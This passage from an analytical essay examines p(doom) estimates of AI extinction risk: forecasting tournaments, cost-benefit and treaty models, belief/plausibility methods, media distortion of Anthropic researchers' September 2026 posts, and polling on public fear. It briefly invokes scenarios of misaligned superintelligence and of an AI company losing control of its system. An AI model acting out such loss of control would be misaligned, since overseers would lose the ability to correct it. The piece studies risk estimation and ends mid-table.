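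Hickman also describes Metaculus's forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its users gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that numerical forecasts can be useful even for a supposedly unique event, though invasions have many precedents.

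Another reply is that ignorance about the future is no reason for complacency. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, responded that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, people would not conclude that everything would be fine just because they did not know what would happen.

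Alexander also thinks that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance. But the result depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Someone equally ignorant about whether humans will go extinct, be permanently disempowered, or survive and stay in charge would have to give each outcome a one-in-three chance, which makes an existential catastrophe 67% likely. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't support a low or a high estimate.

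Narayanan and Kapoor did not entirely follow their own advice. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know that if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable.

A government that compares costs with benefits cannot avoid assuming some probability. A measure is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the risk, *r* is the share of it that the measure removes, *V* is the value of preventing the harm and *c* is the cost. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Suppose a measure costs $1,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk. It is then worthwhile if the risk of death is above 1,000 / (0.1 × 10,000,000), or 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure on these grounds is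 acting as though the risk were lower. It could also reject the measure as unfair to the people who would pay, which would imply no particular probability.

Such calculations yield large budgets. Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3% from COVID-19. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even if the risk is as low as LeCun estimates. But that calculation assumes that the money would eliminate the risk, which no known programme could do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not consider what incentives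 it would have.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about unreliable inputs because the amount worth spending to prevent a catastrophe depends on its estimated probability. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, while eliminating a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which can make almost any probability large enough to justify almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal damnation justifies believing in God.

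### A treaty proposal and a model of treaties

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use p(doom) as a premise. They work with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but their argument does not depend on the pair's near certainty. They write that many experts see around a 10% chance of extinction and consider even that unacceptable, because society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

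One proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already on the market, had used about four times as many. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips (or the equivalent) outside a monitored facility, and some research would become illegal.

The claim about experts is fair, since many of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least 10%, though the median was 5% on most versions of the question. Using 5% would hardly weaken the argument. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is above a risk hundreds of times smaller than 10%. A government would most need to know how far the agreement would reduce the risk, which no survey of p(doom) can show. The government would have to weigh that reduction against drawbacks that Scher and colleagues acknowledge, including lost benefits from AI, some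 danger of authoritarian rule, and the end of America's lead.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use p(doom) as a number in a formula. They studied AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how the owner was using them, and asked whether two rival powers would keep an agreement that relied on such chips.

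In their model, each power gets a benefit of 1 if both keep the agreement. If one cheats, a race begins. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. With *p* as the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* as the cheat's chance of winning if it does not, cheating is worth *U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* on average. The agreement is stable if this is less than 1, which means

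*w* < 1 / (*U* × (1 − *p*)).

Aarne and Petrie assume that *U* is at most 1.5 and *p* is at least 10%. They raise the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey to 10% because a race should be more dangerous than AI development in general and might also lead to war. The limit on *w* is then 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%, so a country would need about a three-in-four chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile.

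If *p* is 5%, the limit becomes 1 / (1.5 × 0.95), or 70%. The conclusion still holds, and the table shows that it would hold even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Limit on *w* if winning is worth 1.2 | If worth 1.5 | If worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 5% | 88% | 70% | 53% |
| 10% | 93% | 74% | 56% |
| 20% | No limit | 83% | 63% |

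If inspectors caught cheating quickly, the cheat's chance of winning would stay close to 50%, which is below nearly every limit in the table. Aarne and Petrie recognise that the value of winning affects the limits much more than p(doom) does. They also misprint the level of risk above which cheating would not be worthwhile even if the cheat were certain to win a race that avoided catastrophe. They give it as 1 / *U*, or 67% in their example, but their inequality makes it 1 − 1 / *U*, or 33%.

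The 74% limit also depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit would drop to 68%, a bigger change than halving p(doom) produces. Governments that used this model would do better to debate how much they value victory and defeat than whether p(doom) is 5% or 10%.

### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. He distinguishes randomness, such as how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. He thinks ignorance is the main problem with AI risk, and that a single probability hides it.

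Suppose someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures their ignorance, and it closes as they see the other faces.

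The same method suits the forecaster who would report a 5% or a 40% risk of doom, depending on how she counted the futures she had not imagined. She can report a Belief in doom of 5% and a Plausibility of 40% without claiming to know how those futures end.

Lohn also shows how to combine experts. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and each is certain to the remaining degree that there will be none. Their views are independent. One method, Yager's rule, multiplies each possible pair of answers:

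- both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so the combined Belief in catastrophe is 3% and its Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%. Dempster's rule instead discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which makes Belief and Plausibility both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%.

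If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% meant "I don't know" instead of "no catastrophe", the combined Belief would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility would be 100%. The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts mean by the remainder, which surveys of p(doom) do not record.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. This would take little effort and could reveal what people disagree about. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration might have judged the evidence for catastrophe equally strong and differed only over the evidence against it.

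The calculations are less useful than the questions. Lohn concedes that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Both rules also assume that experts are independent, but AI forecasters have mostly read the same arguments. A government with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% still has to decide how much to spend. Plausibility will also be high for almost anything poorly understood, so a government that acted on it alone would be alarmed very easily.

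### Forecasts that governments can check or use

Governments can also ask for forecasts of harms they can count. In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime, about twice as much as in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's annual figures will show how accurate these forecasts are, and police forces and banks can prepare for either amount.

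Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of forecasting because a good record on such questions is evidence of skill on similar ones. They add that the question has to measure something important. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

To choose between policies, a government needs to know how each would change the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* began to address this by asking 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about epidemics caused by people and about safeguards. The median specialist put the yearly risk of such an epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

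Abaluck (*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, 2026) proposes building such forecasts into regulation. AI forecasters would have read-only access to each leading company's code and research notes. They would estimate, for instance, the chance that releasing a model without extra safeguards would contribute to a biological incident killing a million people within a year. If the probability rose above a set level, the company would have to pause until the probability fell back below it. Abaluck admits that the level is hard to choose, because even a modest existential risk might justify a shutdown. He would first test the forecasters on events that happen often enough to check their accuracy.

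Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about cause and effect. Alexander uses elections to illustrate the problem, but it applies equally to AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and governments would restrict it 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that restrictions halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it isn't. A perfect forecaster would then put the risk at 7.9% if governments restrict AI and 2.7% if they don't. Restrictions would seem to triple the risk, because governments mostly impose them when AI is already dangerous.

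AI forecasters could reduce this problem by working through more combinations of circumstances than a human panel has the stamina for. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI forecasters distinguish cause from coincidence in *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which governments can't do with AI policy.

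### Measures worth taking at most estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the existential risk is negligible. The break-even formula shows how widely people with different estimates might agree on a policy. The table uses invented costs and effects and a value of $10 million per life, and it leaves out future generations.

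| Measure | Cost per person | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of AI accidents | $10 | 2% | 0.005% |
| A large safety research programme | $1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| A long halt to AI development | $50,000 | 80% | 0.6% |

Someone who put the risk at 0.01%, the upper limit LeCun once gave, should support accident reporting. The superforecasters' 0.38% would also justify the research programme, and the AI experts' 3% would justify all three measures. People whose estimates differ 300-fold could therefore agree on accident reporting and argue about p(doom) only when deciding on the halt.

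Reporting could be worthwhile even without any existential risk, because it could help companies avoid ordinary accidents. Protecting power grids from hackers and detecting epidemics early could also be worthwhile without that risk. But the reader who challenged Narayanan and Kapoor also asked whether governments should make sure that their policies help if the risk is high. Measures chosen because nobody objects to them could be far too weak if the risk is 20%.

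The formula also supports a halt only if *r* is positive. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, a halt would be a mistake at any p(doom). People who agree on p(doom) can therefore still disagree about the policy.

### Who gets to decide

Recht objects to quantified forecasts on democratic grounds. He cites Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who calls formal risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses "technologies of hubris" because putting numbers on uncertainty makes it seem controllable. Once experts have turned a decision into a technical problem, the people it affects can no longer take part unless they have the right training. Recht also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that more science seldom settles a political dispute. Each side can always find new uncertainties in the other's forecasts, and eventually the people in power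 decide anyway.

The risk of shutting people out is real, because many of the inputs to these calculations are political rather than scientific. They include how much a country values beating its rivals, whether future generations count and what a life is worth. In the treaty model, the value of winning affected the result more than p(doom) did. If experts publish only a recommendation, nobody else can see what they assumed. But removing the numbers would not necessarily give citizens more influence. It is easier for a voter to challenge a published assumption that a life is worth $10 million than a minister's statement that experts are worried. Governments could ask forecasters for probabilities and leave the value judgments to elected representatives, provided that both are made public.

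Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious discussion of AI policy. He notes that people make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company had not seriously considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A government with a perfectly accurate p(doom) could make a similar mistake by preparing for terrorists who misuse AI when the greater danger was a company losing control of its own system.

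## How an estimate changes on its way to the public

Most people come across estimates of AI risk in headlines and social media posts, not in surveys or forecasting reports. By then the estimate may have a different deadline or even a different author. In September 2026 this happened to two short posts on X within days. Reporters quoted the posts at length, so the changes are easy to see.

### Two posts with two deadlines

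On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his central claim, made without a probability, that the people developing AI sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

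Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, referring to the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years.

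News outlets disagreed even about the dates of the posts. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* placed Coxon's thread on the Sunday, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* placed Hubinger's reply on the Wednesday. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) confirms that Coxon posted on Tuesday. A note by the journalist Yashar Ali (2026) summarised both posts at 04:24 UTC on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday evening in California. By Thursday, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

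The two men had made different claims. Coxon described what people in the industry thought could happen by about 2030, without saying how likely it was. Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending in September 2036.

### How the coverage combined them

In its first report, Axios said the researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", which fits Coxon's deadline but not Hubinger's. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and credited both to Coxon, although the article described the two claims separately. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, mistakenly attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* combined the two men's words in a single quotation.

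The 2030 deadline also appeared in better-known places. The Irish Times opinion column *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was worth investing in a pension and put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". In the newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted Hubinger's post accurately but described it a few paragraphs later as a forecast for 2030.

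Moving the deadline changes the claim a great deal. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance of extinction by September 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure probably implies an even lower chance by then if he thinks most of the danger will come after somebody builds superintelligence. With a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036.

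Hubinger's wording made the mistake easier. "Within the next decade" can mean the next ten years or the 2030s, and he was replying to a post about "the end of the decade". Careless readers would have been less likely to confuse the two timeframes if he had written "by 2036".

Other outlets omitted or added details. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omitted the deadline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in the widely quoted post. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* (2026) reported that Hubinger considered the current risk low, but its headline used Coxon's deadline.

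Some versions were milder than the posts. Another Axios article said the researchers had "acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of extinction. That phrase would cover a chance of one in a billion, and "acknowledged" makes an opinion sound like an admitted fact. A second Fortune article said some developers believed AI could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, a phrase that could also describe a single fatal accident.

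Reports also changed who was said to be speaking. The Next Web explained that Hubinger had given a personal estimate and not a company forecast, but it called him an "executive". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* went much further and presented an employee's fear as a threat from his employer. The resignation even has an entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI system wrote at least part of the entry, and the OECD says the database does not represent its official views.

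Hubinger's job title may have led people to treat his guess as a finding. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most non-technical people, including journalists, would assume that a number from Anthropic's head of alignment science was an expert estimate. Gold, a software engineer, offered no survey to support this, but it is plausible. Hubinger knows far more than the public about how companies train AI, and he can see unreleased models. But the forecasting tournaments found no proof that people with such knowledge can predict catastrophe.

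### Three other estimates

Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include extinction, but also a dictatorship or a very destructive war. Windows Central restated this as a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all". Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and listed Amodei at 10–25%, an earlier range that Axios had described as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026), a Gizmodo article, did much the same. Amodei's probability of extinction may be far below 25%, and it can't be determined from any of these statements.

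TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* quoted Amodei in its headline but compared the risk to a one-in-four chance of your car exploding each time you turn the key. Amodei had given a single probability for the whole future of AI, whereas the car's risk recurs with every trip, so its driver would have a 94% chance of an explosion within ten trips.

A small change of wording can distort a survey result even more. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Shortening this to "5% of researchers expect extinction" turns a probability into a share of researchers. If every researcher gave a 5% chance, the median would be 5%, but nobody would expect extinction. The shortened version also suggests that the other 95% are unworried, when at least four in ten respondents gave a probability of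 10% or more.

The third example came in November 2026, after the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a long post that Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, wrote in response. Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI would, within a year, stop people from "going about life normally". His estimate included death and enslavement, but also side effects such as major wars or the release of biological weapons. A war that drove you from your home would count, even if most of humanity was unharmed.

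After quoting Shlegeris and Hubinger, Wennerberg wrote that most people would go out of their minds if they believed there was "a 10-50% chance of human extinction next year". But Shlegeris's 20% was an upper limit on his probability of extinction within the year, and Hubinger's figure was for ten years, so neither had said that.

Estimates from the same person can also seem to conflict. Wright notes that Hubinger had previously put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. Hubinger could hold both that view and his later estimate of "more than 10%", because an existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, the older figure has no deadline as Wright gives it, and "more than 10%" sets only a minimum. A reader who missed these differences might think he had become far more optimistic.

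### What gets lost

An estimate can lose any of five parts, and the table gives an example of each.

| Part lost | Original claim | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (Amodei) | 25% that AI dooms us all |
| Deadline | Over 10% within ten years (Hubinger) | Over 10% by 2030 |
| Condition | Near-certain extinction if anyone builds superintelligence (Yudkowsky) | A p(doom) above 95% |
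| Spread of opinion | Half gave 5% or less, a quarter gave at least 19% (AI Impacts) | Researchers put the risk at 5% |
| Speaker | One employee's estimate (Hubinger) | A warning from Coxon, or a threat from Anthropic |

The third row comes from Shendruk's list, which puts Yudkowsky at over 95% and Sam Altman at over 0% in the same column. The list leaves out Yudkowsky's condition, that somebody builds superintelligence, so he also seems to be predicting that somebody will build it.

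Coxon's post had already left out the range of opinion among AI developers before any journalist saw it. He wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, as though they agreed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies hold similar views, but is not sure they are a majority. Lambert himself considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes the risk of AI-caused disasters seriously.

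An estimate tends to become more alarming when a report leaves out which outcome it refers to, because extinction is the worst thing that "doom" can mean. Other changes can work in either direction. Dropping Yudkowsky's condition strengthens his claim, while the condition Maxwell added weakens Hubinger's. These examples were recorded because someone made a mistake, so they cannot show how often reporters make such mistakes or whether most of the mistakes exaggerate the danger.

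### Whether insiders should publish their numbers

Several technologists thought Hubinger should not have given a number at all. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026), an engineer who builds computers, recalled that as a first-year student he had run into a crowded computer room and shouted that a virus was spreading. People switched off their machines and lost their work, and some refused to believe him when he admitted it was a prank. He concluded that because the public has to trust experts, experts must be most careful when they raise an alarm. He also worried that frightened experts take one another's fear as evidence, until there seems to be a consensus.

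Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger seems to believe what he wrote. But sincere experts can cause a panic too, so Cantrill's advice does not depend on the comparison. Cantrill himself misattributed the 10% figure to Coxon and described Hubinger as agreeing with it.

Cantrill also cited Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But to reach 10%, someone who initially puts the probability at one in a million needs evidence about a thousand times as strong as someone who starts at one in a thousand does. Hubinger and Cantrill could therefore examine the same evidence, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether 10% is outrageous.

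Gold did not object to insiders warning people, as long as they left out the percentage. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thought no data supported the number. He also noted that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience.

Without the percentage, Hubinger's post would have said only that AI "could" kill everyone, which is true whether the probability is 0.1% or 90%. *Fear Is Not an Argument* (Lemire, 2026) called the claim that AI might soon kill us all "vague and unfalsifiable". An insider can't satisfy both Gold and Lemire. With a number, readers can at least see that Hubinger is much more worried than the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey and much less worried than Yudkowsky.

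Wright objected more to how companies use such numbers. He says company leaders announce a chance of apocalypse, say that superintelligence is coming anyway, and present themselves as the only people who can make it safe. He thinks the theory that the warnings are marketing is partly true, but concedes that a company gains nothing if frightened customers boycott it. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded to such accusations by saying that he and his colleagues were really scared and that it was not "galaxy brained marketing".

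The marketing theory does not fit Coxon well. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

Coxon's post also contains the best argument for speaking plainly. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the public has been hearing a milder view than the one held by the people who know most about these systems. Those people are imposing a risk on the public, which has a reasonable claim to know how large they think it is.

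Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would be alarmed, but angrier to learn that he had believed this for years and kept quiet.

Some journalists defended publication on similar grounds. Axios' editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought members of Congress needed to know that AI's creators believed a catastrophe was possible. The Next Web considered the number newsworthy, correct or not, because the person paid to work on the problem had stated it openly. Both treat the estimate as evidence of what Hubinger, who has influence over the risk, believes. That is the right way to read it, because the public can learn little from it about the true risk.

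This defence justifies telling people what you believe, but not presenting a guess as a measurement. An insider who gives a number should also explain roughly where it came from. Hubinger marked the estimate as his own by writing "I personally think", but in the quoted post he gave no reasons for choosing 10% over 2% or 40%.

Publishing the estimate may also do harm that is hard to measure. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but called the first ten days of the debate "absurd and irresponsible". Lambert feared that opponents of regulation would now dismiss every safety concern as a delusion, making it harder for people who worry about AI disasters but not extinction to be heard. That may happen, but so far it is only his prediction.

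### Whether careful wording would have been heard

Researchers had issued more cautious warnings for years, but few had reached so many people so quickly. Blunter language may not be the whole explanation, because much else had changed since the earlier warnings. Fortune compared Coxon's resignation with previous ones and pointed out that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and there was no public backlash against AI. In February and March 2026, polls began to show majority opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

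Lambert suggests the earlier warnings failed to spread because conditions weren't right. By September, the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem had made many more people pay attention. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread as far as it did. Hubinger, who still worked at the company, then replied, which gave the story a second insider. Axios wrote that this made the warning "vastly more explosive".

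Wennerberg's essay compares a blunt warning with a hedged one. He thought Hubinger had mentioned extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid", while Shlegeris had buried it under "dry qualifiers". To him, both sounded too calm for people who believed what they were saying, and protesters with posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL" were easier to believe. Yet his essay shows that a long, careful post can still leave a reader thinking about extinction next year, even though Shlegeris had specified the outcomes he meant.

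A forecaster can add details that define a claim without adding hedges that weaken it. Hubinger could have written, "I'd guess there's more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036. Many AI researchers would say less." This is nearly as short as what he posted and just as blunt, but it gives a date that nobody could mistake for 2030 and makes clear that other experts disagree. Headline writers might still have dropped the second sentence, and nobody can know whether this version would have spread as widely. Researchers could test the effect on understanding by showing people different versions and asking them what the author had claimed.

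## What doom messages do to public opinion

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. This does not show that doom forecasts persuaded them, because they have also used AI, read about the break-in at Hugging Face and seen films about killer robots. To measure a message's effect, researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not receive it. The next best method is to survey the same people before and after they receive it.

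### What people tell pollsters

Four American polls since October 2025 have produced figures between 27% and 73%. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) ran the first. The magazine The Argument published the second, which Jain (2026) described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The firm Public First ran the third online for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. The fourth is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

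| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% in total, after rounding) |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
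| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The results probably differ because of the questions' wording, not because fear of extinction halved between October and June, when other polls showed opinion of AI getting worse. Yahoo/YouGov set no deadline, and its published answers do not include "not sure", so undecided people had to pick a side. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct".

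Politico's respondents rated a risk rather than predicting an outcome. Someone who put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5% could fairly call that a significant risk, so the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk may include many people who think it probably won't happen. Even the 17% are hard to interpret, since a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while doubting that it will. At the other end, 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

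Some answers to the Yahoo/YouGov poll are hard to reconcile. Of those polled, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% thought both. More people considered AI likely to destroy humanity (53%) than expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity (47%), and only 32% expected a mostly negative effect on their own lives. At least a fifth of the sample therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect it to be mostly bad for them.

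These people may have had a distant future in mind, or they may have agreed with a dramatic sentence without thinking through what it implied, so the 53% is a poor estimate of the share of Americans who have a p(doom) above 50%.

### How highly people rank AI

People who think extinction is likely do not seem to treat AI as an urgent political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction evidently made little difference to how people ranked AI.

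Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. A voter who can pick only two issues can worry about AI and still choose the cost of living and health care. Some may also expect extinction to come long after the next election, or doubt that their vote would affect it. In 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

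### Whether September 2026 changed opinion

Politico's poll alone cannot show whether the warnings raised the figure to 63%, even though it began five days after Coxon announced his resignation. To measure a change, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after.

YouGov has asked for several years how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a 2023 survey of 20,810 adults, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). On 20 November that year, about 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned (YouGov, 2023). In February and March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That wording covers AI and every other technology, so it might have produced a higher figure than in 2023 if fear of AI had grown. But people may find a named danger more frightening than an unnamed one, as AI Impacts' respondents seemed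 to.

The later figures show a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The rise could have happened at any point in those three years, so it cannot be attributed to the September posts. Politicians may have caused some of it, since President Trump has played down the danger and many voters follow their party's leaders. Politico found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

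Quinnipiac's question about everyday life provides the best comparison across September. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At the end of September, after three weeks of heavy coverage, the figure was 53%.

Opinion of AI had already worsened before the September warnings. The 55% in March was up 11 points from April 2025. Semafor reported in July that in another poll, by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to nearly 40% within a year. The warnings had no visible effect on answers to Quinnipiac's question, but they may have increased fear of extinction, which that question does not measure.

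Even a sudden jump in that fear would be hard to attribute to Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, because within days Dario Amodei called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. To isolate the effect of one post, researchers would have to show it to a random half of a sample.

### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to measuring the effect of a message. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and the end, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 of the about 180 people who came.

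The main question was how likely AI would be to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded". The answers are conditional on that assumption, so they should be higher than estimates of the overall probability. Attendees chose from seven ranges. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% after it, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

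That 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Most attendees (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by a whole range because enough people crossed the boundary at 60%.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
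|---|---|---|---|---|
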